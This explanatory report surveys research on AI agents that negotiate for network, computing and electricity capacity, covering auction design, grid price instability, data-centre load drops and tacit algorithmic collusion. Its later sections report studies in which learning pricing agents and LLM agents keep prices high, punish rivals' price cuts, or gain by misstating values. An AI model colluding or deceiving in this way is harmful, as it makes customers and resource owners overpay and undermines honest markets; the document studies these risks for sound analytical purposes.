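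The principle is sound, but the experiment exaggerates the contrast. The average-based agent treats an average delay below 9.5 milliseconds as a waste of capacity, so it aims for between 9.5 and 10. The cautious agent differs from it in three ways, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from CVaR and how much from the extra margin. The average-based agent's reported delay of 7.4 milliseconds or less in 99.999 per cent of cases also can't be right if it describes the same data, because 11 of 200 negotiations ended above 10 milliseconds.

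### The operator-platform study

In a later study, *AI-Native Orchestration in the 6G Continuum*, Carballo González, Chergui and colleagues (2026) found that caution could save energy. They added negotiating agents to the Operator Platform, a design from the mobile industry association GSMA that lets operators offer network functions through common interfaces. The agents exchange offers through A2A. In the test case, a vehicle-safety service and a high-volume service shared 550 Mbps of radio capacity and one pool of processor capacity. Each per cent of the processor could handle 2 Mbps, or 200 Mbps at full use, so if all traffic passed through the processor, its capacity would run out long before the radio capacity did.

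The power formula is a straight line:

P = fixed power + 0.1 × r + 0.2 × c

Here r is the data rate in Mbps, c is the percentage of the processor in use and P is in watts. Full use of both resources adds 55 + 20 = 75 watts to the fixed power.

Both kinds of reasoning kept the vehicle service at its 10-millisecond limit. With CVaR, the worst-case delay of the high-volume service fell from about 77 to 49 milliseconds, and the median energy saving rose from about 3.5 to 5.5 per cent. The earlier study, which assumed different power consumption for bandwidth and processing and a different pool of capacity, had found the opposite effect on energy. The energy needed to meet delay limits reliably may depend on such assumptions.

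Both results also depend on estimates of very rare events. Carballo González and colleagues ran 100 simulations for each risk assessment, too few to directly show what happens once in 100,000 cases. The 2026 anchoring study instead assumes that delays follow an exponential distribution. The CVaR is then always the average multiplied by 1 − ln(0.00001), or about 12.5, so a service with a 10-millisecond limit needs an average delay of 0.8 milliseconds or less. If real delays follow another distribution, the guarantee may be much weaker than it looks, or meeting it may use many more resources than necessary.

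### Opening offers and selective memory

*Anchoring* is the tendency to stay close to the first number in a negotiation. *A Tutorial on Cognitive Biases in Agentic AI-Driven 6G Autonomous Networks* (Chergui, Rezazadeh and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of making the opening offer over 200 trials. With a fixed opening, each agent asked for the bandwidth that its digital twin estimated to be safe. The high-volume service had a delay of about 10 milliseconds, although its limit was 50, and energy savings stayed at about 12 per cent. With a random opening, the high-volume service's delay rose to as much as 25 milliseconds and the median energy saving rose to about 17.5 per cent. The delay-critical service stayed within its limit.

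This is weak evidence of a bias in language models. In the random condition, the published code draws a number, prompts the model to propose it, and then uses that number. The random openings also tend to be lower than the fixed one. For the high-volume service, the most likely random opening is about 14 per cent lower. Starting lower may have saved the energy, whether or not the offer was random.

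The 2026 study adds a reason to open with a low request. If the two opening requests together exceed the cell's capacity, both agents must make large concessions, which can push a service over its delay limit. An agent that asks for less than it needs leaves room to adjust. This makes sense when the agents will correct the shares together, but a rival might accept the low request and keep the rest.

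In a second test from the tutorial, one agent controlled radio bandwidth and tried to save energy, while another controlled server capacity and tried to reduce delay. Both consulted the same record of earlier negotiations. Ordinary retrieval returned nearly five successes for every failure, mostly from the last few trials. The researchers changed the ranking so that failures scored higher and cases lost rank more slowly as they aged. The agents then saw roughly equal numbers of successes and failures. Over 30 trials, the median energy saving was 12.5 per cent without memory, 27 per cent with ordinary memory and 38 per cent with the revised ranking.

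In a sample transcript from this test, each agent began by openly stating its goal. The server agent asked for 40 MHz, but its message predicted two different delays for the same setting, 10.27 milliseconds in the explanation and 3.91 milliseconds at the end. The radio agent relied on the lower figure and offered 30 MHz, which the server agent accepted. The contradiction did no harm here, but a rival firm would need some way to check such a claim.

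### What carries over to rival firms

None of these agents had separate owners in the commercial sense. Researchers ran both sides, and nobody gained or lost real money.

| Study | Whom the agents spoke for | What stood in for money | Could a lie have paid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatzistefanidis and colleagues, Agoran | Three invented customers and the network | Modelled prices and budgets | Yes, by overstating a need, but the researchers set the needs |
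| *Symbiotic Agents* | Invented tenants and the operator | Nothing; the agents had target data rates | Yes, by exaggerating a demand, but the test did not cover this |
| Chergui and colleagues, worst-case delay | Two services in one network | An energy score | No built-in reward for it |
| Chergui and colleagues, opening offers | Two services in one network | An energy score | No, and a program told agents when to give way |
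| Chergui and colleagues, memory | The radio and server parts of one system | An energy score | No, and the agents shared goals and records |
| Carballo González and colleagues | Two services sharing one pool | An energy score | No built-in reward for it |

Even Agoran's modelled prices gave customers little reason to economise on scarce radio bandwidth, because its cost formula covers computing and storage but not bandwidth. In the first phase, the factory's 35 Mbps cost €132, while the sensors' 38 Mbps cost €2.

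According to *Spectrum & RAN Sharing* (2026), a study of commercial 5G in Spain, rival operators share radio networks to reduce costs while remaining independent companies, and the technical standard allows up to six operators to share one network. Agents could plausibly divide capacity in such a network, and parts of the experiments would still be useful there. An optimiser can rule out impossible deals before bargaining starts, and ordinary code can enforce a delay limit whoever owns the agents.

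Worst-case reasoning would matter more in negotiations between firms, where a seller can win business by neglecting it. A seller's agent that looks only at averages underestimates the capacity it needs to keep a promise, so it can quote a lower price than a more careful competitor. The buyer finds out only when the service fails. Competition could therefore favour the less careful agent unless the contract sets a large penalty for broken promises.

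The openness would be harder to keep between competing operators. Carballo González and colleagues note that the operators' agents need to see part of each other's network state, which may conflict with competition between the companies and with data rules. They also note that current versions of the platform lack the existing standard interfaces for billing and ordering. An agent could therefore agree on a share of capacity without being able to charge for it.

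*Learning Market Competition in Shared Spectrum* (2026) instead simulates rival providers that use the same radio spectrum, so each one's service quality depends on how much the others use. The providers learn what prices to set, or what quantities to sell, without knowing demand in advance. The study examines whether this congestion makes tacit collusion more or less likely, a question it describes as largely unexplored. Its agents compete for customers and do not negotiate with each other, so it does not show how the bargaining agents would behave if they had a reason to conceal something.

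## Buying the three resources together, and failures that need no collusion

The agents in the mobile-network tests could settle radio and processor capacity in one negotiation, because one operator controlled both. A buyer that needs processors, electricity and a network path from three companies has a harder job. The three are *complements*, meaning they are worth more together than apart.

Suppose a start-up can earn $9,000 from an afternoon of computing, and expects to pay $1,500 for electricity and $1,500 for a network path. If it were sure of getting both, it could bid up to $6,000 for the processors. But it has to buy the processors first, and it has an independent 80 per cent chance of getting each of the other two, so it has only a 64 per cent chance of getting both. Even if it finds out about both before it pays for either, it can bid at most 0.64 × $6,000 = $3,840 without expecting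 a loss. A rival that already has electricity and a path can take the processors for $4,000, though it may have a less valuable use for them. Economists call this the *exposure problem*, in which a buyer must either bid low or risk paying for something it can't use.

### When no separate prices work

In some cases, even perfect information about prices would not help. Suppose one block each of processors, electricity and network capacity is for sale for the afternoon, and three buyers each need two of them:

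- A research lab with its data on site needs processors and electricity.
- A video company with its own generator needs processors and the network path.
- A university with its own processors needs electricity and the network path.

Each pair is worth $3,000 to its buyer, and a single block is worth nothing. The sellers would accept any price rather than leave their capacity unused.

Separate prices clear this market only if every buyer gets what it wants at those prices and any unsold block has a price of zero. Any two of the pairs share a block, so only one buyer can win. Suppose the lab wins, and will pay at most $3,000 for processors and electricity together. Nobody buys the network path, so its price is zero. The video company will then stay out only if the processors cost at least $3,000, and the university only if the electricity does. The lab would have to pay at least $6,000, twice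 its limit. The same contradiction arises if either of the others wins. If each block costs $1,600, nobody buys anything, and if each costs $1,400, two buyers compete for each block.

### Which services separate prices can handle

In 2026, Lovén and colleagues worked out which combinations of services a market can price separately. Their agents buy digital services that run on devices, nearby servers and distant data centres, so the analysis covers computing and network capacity but not an electricity market.

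They draw the services as a *dependency graph*. Each point is a service with limited capacity, and arrows lead from it to the services that rely on it. The services that agents buy are at the far end of the graph. Each supporting service has a group of these end services that use its capacity. The graph is *laminar* if, for any two of these groups, either they have no services in common or one contains the other, like teams within departments.

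In a laminar graph, an operator can find the best allocation by serving the most valuable task first, then the next, until capacity runs out. When groups overlap, this method can miss the best allocation. Suppose two servers have room for one task each. One task needs both servers and is worth $10, and two others need one server each and are worth $7 each. An operator that serves the most valuable task first earns $10 and blocks the two tasks that are together worth $14.

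Separate prices would still work here. If each server costs $6, the $10 task would cost $12 for its two servers, so it drops out and the two $7 tasks go ahead. Prices can fail when the groups overlap in a loop, as in the three-buyer example. There the lab and the video company both need the processors, the video company and the university both need the path, and the university and the lab both need the electricity.

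| How end services share capacity | Do clearing prices exist? | Is it best to serve the most valuable task first? |
|---|---|---|
| In separate or nested groups | Always | Always |
| In groups that overlap like links in a chain | Always | Not always |
| In three groups that overlap in a loop | Not always | Not always |

These results assume that each task needs one unit of one end service and that its value to its owner does not depend on the owner's other tasks. Lovén and colleagues looked for clearing prices on computer-generated graphs. They found them in all 32,400 rounds on the graphs where theory guarantees them, but found none in about 8 per cent of rounds on the other graphs.

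An operator also needs to know what the tasks are worth. A *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves* (VCG) auction gives agents a reason to bid honestly by charging each winner for the value that others lose because it takes part. In the two-server example, if the owner of one $7 task had stayed away, the $10 task would have won. The owner of the other $7 task gets $7 of value, so the charge is $10 − $7 = $3. A bidder can't lower this charge by changing its bid, which affects only whether it wins. Bidding honestly is therefore the best strategy, but only if the operator finds the best allocation. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem does not rule out this result, because the sellers in the model have no private costs to misstate.

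### What the simulations found

The main experiment compared three small graphs under heavy demand: a tree, the same tree with one extra arrow that made two groups overlap, and a graph in which every supporting point served every end service. Serving the most valuable tasks first was always best on the tree and the fully shared graph, as the theory requires. On the overlapping graph, this rule fell short of the best possible value in 14.7 per cent of rounds, but even in the worst of 2,000 rounds it achieved 95.3 per cent of that value.

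Dishonest bids caused more trouble. Lovén and colleagues searched for profitable lies at 20 combinations of agent numbers and capacity. With VCG charges, they found none on the tree or the fully shared graph. On the overlapping graph, where the simple rule picked the winners, agents could gain by lying in 13 of the 20 cases. In an ordinary market with rising and falling prices, lying could pay even on the tree. When capacity was a tenth of its normal level, an agent could profit from a lie in 94 per cent of runs, usually by overstating the value of its tasks by 10 to 30 per cent. A well-behaved graph such as the tree is therefore not enough to keep agents honest, because the payment rule must also remove the gain from lying.

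The market also had only a modest advantage over simpler pricing. At medium demand, it did better than a posted price that the seller adjusted every round, much as cloud companies adjust spot prices. At high demand, the adjusted price did better in four of six comparisons.

Lovén and colleagues propose that *integrators* buy the separate resources and sell them as a bundle. An integrator with enough processors for 100 jobs, electricity for 80 and network capacity for 60 would offer 60 complete jobs. Its customers would never be left with one resource they couldn't use without the others, and the integrator would manage the complicated dependencies between resources itself.

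On the overlapping graph, an integrator cut the share of faulty rounds from 14.7 per cent to zero and the typical delay by 17 per cent. But it did so by setting capacity aside, so the system accepted about a fifth fewer tasks, and this lighter load shortened the delay. Translating between systems would also have added 31 to 41 milliseconds per task, cancelling the time saved. On the fully shared graph, where one number describes the available capacity exactly, the integrator accepted more tasks but ran 9 per cent slower.

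Rules can create overlaps too. When the researchers gave two services in different places a joint capacity budget, the simple rule began to fail in 14.4 per cent of rounds on the tree. They expect some data-residency rules to cause the same problem, such as one that allows a service to run in the EU only if another does. Splitting the budget by location solved the problem, but the system then accepted about ten fewer tasks per round.

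The simulation includes only buyers. It does not test whether an integrator would report its capacity honestly, a question Lovén and colleagues leave open. An integrator that controls the only route through a region would also have market power over everyone who needs the bundle.

### Auctions for whole packages

In a *combinatorial auction*, buyers bid on packages, and the auctioneer accepts the combination of bids with the highest total value. The start-up could bid $9,000 for processors, electricity and a path together, and would pay nothing if it didn't get all three. In the three-buyer example, the auctioneer would sell one of the pairs and leave the third block unused.

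*The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute* (Salmon, 2025) describes a plan to run such auctions by the exchange company OneChronos and Auctionomics, a firm co-founded by the economist Paul Milgrom. Governments have used Milgrom's designs to auction radio spectrum. A buyer of computing power might prefer Nvidia's B200 chips but accept more hours on the older H100 at a lower total price. Another might agree to pause its job for a few hours if somebody else needed the machines urgently. An AI agent would turn these preferences, written in plain English, into detailed bids. The companies hinted in September 2025 that the market would open soon.

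Package bidding has two well-known drawbacks. The number of possible packages doubles with every item on sale, so ten items form 1,023 packages and 30 items form more than a billion, too many for anyone to value one by one. Auctions therefore let buyers state rules, such as "either of these two, but not both". Salmon argues that AI agents make a market for computing power possible because they can write such bids. They would save work, but the principal still has to know what a delay or a slower chip would cost it. The principal also has to reveal much of its production plan to the auctioneer.

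The other drawback is the amount of computation the auctioneer has to do. Choosing the best combination of bids is *NP-hard*, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. Good software can often find an answer close to the best in minutes, which is fast enough for an auction held the day before but not for one that has to decide in under a second.

US grid operators already face a version of this problem. A power station may cost $20,000 to start, and the market price may not cover that cost even when the cheapest schedule for the whole grid includes the station. The grid operator then makes up the difference with a separate payment. Markets for computing power and network capacity could do the same, but somebody has to fund the payments, and outsiders find them harder to check than a single published price.

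VCG charges protect an auction against a single liar but not against a group. Suppose one buyer bids $3,000 for processors and electricity together. A second buyer wants only the processors and a third only the electricity. Each values its item at $1,000, so both should lose. If each bids $3,000 instead, they both win. Each winner is charged only for the value its presence takes from the other bidders, as measured by their bids. That is zero here, because without either winner the best total from the remaining bids would be $3,000, the same as the other winner's bid. Two agents that exaggerated in this way would pay nothing for goods worth $3,000 to another buyer.

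### When every agent follows the same price

Agents can also cause trouble when they act separately and lawfully. In the heatwave example, power costs $400 per MWh in one region and $60 in another. A hundred data centres can each move 10 megawatts (MW) of work. The first few that move save money and help the strained grid. If all hundred move in the same five minutes, they add 1,000 MW of demand to the cheap region and may make it the more expensive of the two. The agents would then have a reason to move back, even though each responded sensibly to the price it saw. Similarly, grid batteries that run the same bidding software may all discharge at once.

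Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter (2011), in *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing*, modelled how prices and demand can chase each other in this way. Their consumers see the wholesale price and adjust how much they use, but do not tell the operator in advance how they will react. In the simplest version, the operator assumes that demand will stay as it was in the last interval, and sets the next price at the cost of the last megawatt needed to meet it:

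next price = marginal cost of supplying the demand that the current price produced

Suppose, for example, that the market balances at $50 and 1,000 MW, and each extra dollar brings another 10 MW of supply. A disturbance pushes the price to $60. If each extra dollar reduces demand by 5 MW, demand falls to 950 MW, the operator then sets a price of $45, and the price swings die out. The swings grow instead if each extra dollar reduces demand by 12 MW.

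| Interval | Price if demand changes by 5 MW per dollar | Price if demand changes by 12 MW per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $60.00 | $60.00 |
| 2 | $45.00 | $38.00 |
| 3 | $52.50 | $64.40 |
| 4 | $48.75 | $32.72 |
| 5 | $50.63 | $70.74 |

Roozbehani and his co-authors state the general condition in terms of *price elasticity*, the percentage change in demand or supply when the price rises by 1 per cent. Write E_D(p) for the elasticity of demand at price p and E_S(p) for that of supply. Prices settle if

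θ = the largest value of |E_D(p) / E_S(p)| at any price < 1

In other words, demand must react less strongly to the price than supply does. At the $50 balance point, the ratio is 0.5 in the stable column and 1.2 in the unstable one. Meeting the condition guarantees that a market settles, but a market that fails it at some price may still settle. The proof also works with other measures of responsiveness in place of elasticity.

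This creates a trade-off, because agents that shift load are useful because they make demand more responsive. Roozbehani and colleagues warn that storage and automated demand response could push the ratio up. The ratio could also rise when power is scarce, since a higher price brings little extra supply once most plants are running at full capacity. That is also when firms would most want their agents to move load.

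The result is theoretical, and the model leaves out limits on power lines and generators. Its most important assumption is that consumers react to prices but don't bid. If an agent told the operator in advance "I will use 10 MW below $80 and none above", the operator could account for its reaction before setting the price. For large data centres, this may be a better remedy than trying to slow their reactions.

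### Data centres that left the grid together

Data centres have already caused sudden swings in demand, though not by trading. On 10 July 2024, a device that protects a power line from lightning failed in Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres. NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, describes the incident in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. Equipment on the line repeatedly tried to restore the connection, causing six faults in 82 seconds. Each lasted less than a tenth of a second, but the local voltage fell to between 25 and 40 per cent of normal.

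Data centres' own equipment, not the utility's, cut demand in the area by about 1,500 MW. Many sites used a scheme that counts voltage dips and switches to backup power after three within a minute. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and demand fell by about 1,260 MW. That load stayed off the grid for hours because staff had to reconnect it by hand. Generation now exceeded demand, so frequency and voltage rose, although neither reached a dangerous level.

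These were protective responses, and no agent compared prices or made an offer. But many separately owned sites used similar settings, so they all responded to the same signal. Sites whose trading agents use the same price threshold could also respond together.

The later events were as large or larger. PJM, which runs the grid across 13 states and Washington, D.C., lists another loss of about 1,500 MW on 17 February 2025 and one of about 3,800 MW on 22 July 2026, the largest in its history. In the 2026 event, a line fault led data centres to drop 2,970 MW. This raised the voltage on the grid, which caused other data centres to drop 1,099 MW. (The two drops add up to more than 3,800 MW because PJM's total is the net fall in demand across its system.) PJM brought the balance between generation and demand back within the required range in nine minutes.

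In the second wave, one group reacted to a voltage change that another group's reaction had caused. Roozbehani and colleagues describe the same kind of feedback with prices. Cryptocurrency mines have the same weakness, and NERC (2026) published a separate review of mines that cut their load during ordinary line faults.

### Too many users on one link

Agents can also overload a shared network link even when none of them makes a mistake. Suppose 100 agents can each send data over a private route, which always takes 60 milliseconds, or over a shared link, where the delay in milliseconds equals the number of agents using it. Agents will choose the link as long as it is faster, so 60 of them end up on it and everyone waits 60 milliseconds, as they would if the link didn't exist. If only 30 used it, they would wait 30 milliseconds and the average across all 100 agents would fall to 51. But any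 agent on the private route could then shorten its own wait by switching to the link.

A price can keep some of the agents off the link. In a method proposed by the mathematician Frank Kelly, each agent offers a payment and gets a share of the capacity in proportion to it. If agent i pays x, the total of all payments is X, and the whole link is worth V to the agent, its gain is

V × (x / X) − x

The method works perfectly if agents take the price per unit as given. Large users know that their own payments raise the price, so they offer less. If one agent values the link at $2 and another at $1, the first should get all of it. When each acts only in its own interest, the first gets two-thirds, and the link produces $1.67 of value instead of $2. Ramesh Johari and John Tsitsiklis proved that this kind of loss cannot exceed a quarter of the maximum possible value.

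In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had agents based on Google's Gemini Pro play this game without communicating. After repeated play, agents instructed to maximise their gain in the current round made the payments that theory predicts for self-interested agents. Two agents that each value the link at $2, for example, would each pay 50 cents for half of it, worth $1, and gain 50 cents.

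In another version, the agents played ten rounds and received a strategy along with the rules. They were told that if everyone cut their payments by the same factor, each would keep the same share for less money. They were also told to signal with a low payment and to punish anyone who took advantage. The agents lowered their payments as instructed. If both pay 10 cents, each still gets half the link but gains 90 cents.

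Yao and colleagues describe this as the best outcome for society, but they count only the agents' gains. The link's owner now receives 20 cents instead of $1, and the capacity is divided exactly as before. For the owner, what the researchers call cooperation is two buyers holding the price down. Because the instructions supplied the plan, the experiment shows that language models can carry out such a strategy but provides less evidence about whether they would find it themselves. When the agents had ten or more rounds but no such hint, they changed their payments slowly, and their final payments depended on their opening moves.

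Limited information made the agents unreliable. With several agents in the game, they cooperated if they could see what each of the others paid, but acted erratically if they saw only the total, even though in theory an agent needs only the total to calculate its best payment. When the instructions did not say how many rounds there would be, the agents wavered between short-term and long-term play. Agents would face similar limits in real markets, which often publish only a price and rarely have a known last round.

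### Slowing the reaction

In the unstable example, where demand changes by 12 MW per dollar, delaying every agent's response equally does not help. If all agents respond to a price that is one interval old, the swings grow just as large but take twice as long to do so.

Random timing works much better. Suppose each agent tosses a coin in every interval and updates its plan only if it gets heads, so that about half of the load responds at a time. The 1,100 MW of demand that led to the $60 price then falls to 990 MW instead of 880 MW. The next two prices are $49 and $50.10, and the market has nearly settled. But about half of the load would also respond late in a real emergency. And a firm that expects the cheap power to run out would prefer its agent not to wait, so the operator would have to require the coin toss or pay firms to use it.

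A *ramp limit* caps how fast demand can change. If total demand in the example can change by no more than 50 MW per interval, prices may keep swinging, but only by about $2.50 on either side of $50. That may be good enough. An operator can check compliance from meter readings without knowing how an agent makes its decisions. NERC's review of the 2024 event recommended that agreements with large sites include ramp rates for connection and reconnection, since a sudden return of load can be as hard to manage as a sudden loss.

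US rules have so far focused on keeping sites connected during brief faults. In October 2026, proposed NERC standards for computing sites of 50 MW or more passed their final ballot, but still needed approval from NERC's board and federal regulators (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). In November, NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). PJM's proposal would require sites of that size to stay connected through specified voltage and frequency disturbances from 16 January 2027, with a year for existing sites to comply. PJM (2026) says this requirement would have reduced the impact of the July event. However, PJM has yet to develop ramp-rate rules, and a site that stays connected through every fault could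 still move its whole load when the price changes.

As a last resort, the grid operator could overrule the agents, but it may lack the authority to do so. In August 2026, PJM asked FERC to approve a scheme that would cut power during shortages to new data centres that had not secured their own supply. Even with approval, PJM could not have switched off a site itself and would have had to rely on utilities and state governments, according to Tom's Hardware's *America's largest grid wants to cut power to new data centers first*. T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers ‘Maximum Gen Alert’* reports that FERC rejected the scheme on 9 October because it would intrude on the states' authority over retail rates and appeared to discriminate against large users. FERC did approve a register of where large sites are and how quickly they plan to increase their demand, which will help PJM plan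 ahead. But an order that has to pass through a utility may well arrive too late to stop agents that can move their load within five minutes.

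## How tacit collusion works, and tests in simulated electricity markets

Suppose two carriers in the load-shifting deal offer equally good routes, each at a cost of $600, and a similar job comes up every five minutes. The buyer takes the cheaper offer, or chooses at random if the two are equal. It would pay a carrier up to $2,600, which is its saving of $3,400 minus the computing provider's $800.

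If the carriers competed only once, each would undercut the other until the price was close to $600. Because they compete repeatedly, they may be able to keep the price far higher without exchanging any messages.

### When it pays to hold the price

Suppose both carriers ask $1,600. Each wins half the jobs and makes $1,000 on each one, or $500 per interval on average. A carrier that asks $1,599 wins the next job for certain and makes $999. But if its rival asks $600 in every later interval, neither makes any money again. The rival's threat to do this is believable, because a carrier that expects the other to ask $600 can't earn more at any other price.

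Let δ again be the value today of a dollar earned one interval later. Holding the price is worth

500 + 500δ + 500δ² + … = 500 / (1 − δ)

This is at least as much as the $1,000 from undercutting if δ is at least 1/2. With n carriers, each earns only 1,000/n per interval by holding the price, while undercutting still brings in about $1,000. The condition becomes

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

Three carriers need a δ of at least 2/3, and ten need 0.9. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, therefore lists the number of competitors first among the relevant factors.

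The condition doesn't depend on the price. At $2,600, both holding the price and undercutting it would earn twice as much, so the threshold is still 1/2. The theory therefore allows any price between $600 and $2,600, and carriers that don't talk to each other need some other way to settle on one. The argument also assumes that the carriers don't know which job will be the last. If both knew, each would undercut on that job, and therefore on the one before it, and so on back to the first.

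A year has 105,120 five-minute intervals, so for a firm that discounts the future at 10 per cent a year, δ is 1.1 to the power of −1/105,120, or about 0.9999991. In theory, firms that patient could sustain collusion in a market of a million carriers. A price war of two intervals is enough to make undercutting unprofitable, because undercutting once brings in an extra $500 and each interval at $600 costs the cheater $500.

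Patience is therefore no obstacle. The carriers do have to notice a price cut, and their software has to learn to answer one.

### Price cuts that are hard to see

Suppose each carrier learns only whether it won the job, not what the other charged. Even if both keep their price at $1,600, each will by chance lose five jobs in a row about every five hours. A carrier that starts a price war after five straight losses would therefore be in one much of the time. If it waits for ten, a false alarm comes only about once a week, but a cheater can undercut ten times before the other retaliates. The cheater could also avoid retaliation by undercutting nine times, letting its rival win one job and starting again.

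Counting wins over a whole day would catch that trick but miss smaller ones. A carrier that undercut in one interval out of 20 would win about 151 of the day's 288 jobs instead of 144, a difference that could easily be luck. Economists call this problem *imperfect monitoring*. Edward Green and Robert Porter showed in 1984 that firms can still keep prices up in such a market, but only with occasional price wars that break out even when nobody has cheated.

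Electricity markets publish more than the names of the winning bidders, but their prices also change with the weather, demand and line outages, so a generator that sees a low price has to work out whether a rival caused it. Better data makes this easier. RenewEconomy's *Regulator outlines fears of AIs and battery trading collusion* reports that the commission that writes the rules for Australia's electricity market believes the risk of collusion has grown, partly because market participants now receive more information that could reveal their competitors' strategies.

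### The pricing experiment that started the debate

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether simple software could learn to keep prices up without being told to. In each period, two simulated sellers of similar products each chose one of 15 prices, and both could see what the other had charged.

The sellers used *Q-learning*, a form of trial and error. The program keeps a table with a row for every situation and a column for every price. Here the situation was the pair of prices from the previous period, so the table had 225 rows and 15 columns. Each entry estimates the profit, now and later, from charging that price in that situation. After every period, the program corrects a single entry:

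new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just earned + δ × best estimate in the next row)

The learning rate, α, sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The main experiment used an α of 0.15 and a δ of 0.95. The programs began by choosing prices at random and experimented less over time. The rows distinguish a rival that held its price from one that cut it, so a program could learn a different response to each.

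Calvano and colleagues measured the result as a profit gain:

Δ = (profit earned − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The two carriers would score 0.5 at a price of $1,600 and 1 at $2,600. The programs' average score ranged from 0.7 to 0.9, depending on how fast they learned and how much they experimented.

To find out what kept prices up, the researchers forced one seller to cut its price for a single period. The other seller then cut its own price, for example from 1.78 to about 1.54. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95 per cent of cases, the forced cut reduced the discounted profit of the seller that made it, typically by 3 to 4 per cent. The programs never learned an endless price war like the one in the carrier example. Calvano and colleagues explain that programs that still experiment would soon start one by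 accident and remain stuck in it.

The profit gain fell from 85 per cent with two sellers to 64 per cent with three and 56 per cent with four. With two sellers, random changes in total demand reduced it to between 70 and 80 per cent. The study did not cover lasting changes in one seller's costs or demand, which a rival can't see. With such changes, a price cut could simply reflect lower costs, and the rival's program would have to learn which cuts to punish.

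Learning was also very slow. At mid-range settings, the programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle, or eight years of five-minute intervals, although profits began to rise much earlier. Training a program in a simulation first may not help a firm much. When the researchers paired trained programs with new partners, the profit gain dropped from 85 to about 20 per cent, then recovered to somewhat below its old level in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

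### Collusion or poor learning?

Prices can also stay high because a program has learned badly. Suppose a carrier's software tries $1,599 a few times early on, happens to lose those jobs to a rival that is still setting prices at random, and never tries that price again. The price then stays at $1,600 even though no rival would punish a cut. Economists call this *spurious* collusion, and use *genuine* collusion only for high prices that depend on the threat of punishment.

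Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, raised this objection with an example from electricity. They simulated a few agents that operated batteries and quickly reached decisions that looked collusive. They showed that the cause could be too little exploration rather than sophistication. Other economists had found high prices even among programs that had no memory, and so could not punish a price cut, or that cared only about the current period, and so had no reason to fear punishment. Something else must have kept those prices up.

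Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) replied in *Algorithmic collusion* that those results came from the way the programs explored. Each program's table started with profit estimates that were far too high. Any price a program tried earned less than estimated, so the program moved on to another, until its estimates matched actual profits. Programs that had no memory and started this way settled on prices well above cost.

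The researchers then repeated the test with random experimentation. The sellers had a unit cost of 1 and a buyer who would pay up to 2. Programs without memory almost always settled at about 1.07, the lowest listed price above cost, which is about $740 on the carriers' scale from $600 to $2,600. Programs with memory and enough patience earned more than 80 per cent of the monopoly profit and punished price cuts.

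This is a good answer for the original experiment, where the same kind of program competed when collusion was impossible and colluded when it was possible, so poor learning is an unlikely explanation. The answer is weaker for other cases. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) shows mathematically that Q-learning firms can get stuck at a high price even if they remember the previous period, because they never learn what undercutting would earn. A program's memory therefore doesn't prove that its high prices depend on punishment. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) lists three known contributors to spurious collusion: little exploration, tables that update only the value of the price just chosen, and sellers that often choose the same price.

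Pricing programs seem likely to explore little in practice. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) points out that exploration carries no penalty when researchers judge only a program's final behaviour. A real firm loses money whenever its software tries a bad price on customers, so it has reason to limit such trials. That would make genuine collusion harder to learn and spurious collusion more likely, though customers would overpay in both cases.

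The risk of collusion also depends on the type of algorithm. Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2025), in *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared table-based Q-learning with two methods that use neural networks. The neural-network methods generally ended up closer to the competitive price, and high prices were less likely still when two different methods competed. But Calvano and colleagues cite work by Kevin Frick in which *actor-critic* programs, where one part chooses the price and another estimates how good the choice was, learned genuine collusion much faster than Q-learning. The most detailed recent test of electricity bidding uses an actor-critic method.

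### Four generators on a seven-node grid

In *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (August 2026), Seredyński and Tsaousoglou simulated a grid with four generators and seven nodes, the points where power enters or leaves. Each generator had an agent that bid on its behalf. In every round, the operator cleared the market and set a separate price at each node.

Each agent controlled one number, the slope of its bids. The bids started at the generator's true cost and rose in a straight line as the generator produced more. For example, with a cost of €20 per MWh and a slope of 100, the generator would ask €70 per MWh at half its capacity. The slope could be anything from 0 to 4,000, in line with the market's price cap of €4,000 per MWh. After each round, an agent saw its own output and profit and the price at every node, but not the other generators' bids or profits.

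The researchers varied the market in three ways:

- The power lines had either realistic limits or enough capacity never to fill up.
- Total demand was 66, 85 or 96 MW.
- The four generators' costs were all €20 per MWh, ranged from €10 to €30, or ranged from €1 to €40.

This gives 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 settings. In each, the agents trained for 100,000 rounds, which would take about eleven months at five minutes a round. They bid at random for the first 4,000 rounds and then experimented less and less. The researchers compared prices in the last 10,000 rounds with the prices that would result if every generator bid its true cost.

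Prices were only modestly above that level without line limits but much higher with them, especially when demand was high and the generators had similar costs. The generators' capacities help explain the difference. Together they could produce 157 MW, and any three of them could meet even the highest demand, so a generator was indispensable only when full lines blocked power from the others.

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou then picked the settings that looked most suspicious. They required stable prices, bids that weren't stuck at the maximum slope, and at least one generator that could have earned more in the short run by changing its bid. Three settings met these criteria, all with line limits.

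### Three tests for collusion

To test whether the agents would punish a deviator, the researchers made one generator choose, in each round, the bid that would be most profitable if the others repeated their last bids. If the agents were colluding, the others should lower their bids, reducing the deviator's profit, and later return to their old bids.

With low demand and large cost differences, the other three generators punished the deviator. With low demand and medium cost differences, only two punished it, but that still made the deviation costly. The third hardly reacted. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou suggest that its capacity mattered less in this setting, so it could leave the punishment to the others. With medium demand and large cost differences, no generator punished the deviator, and it kept its gain.

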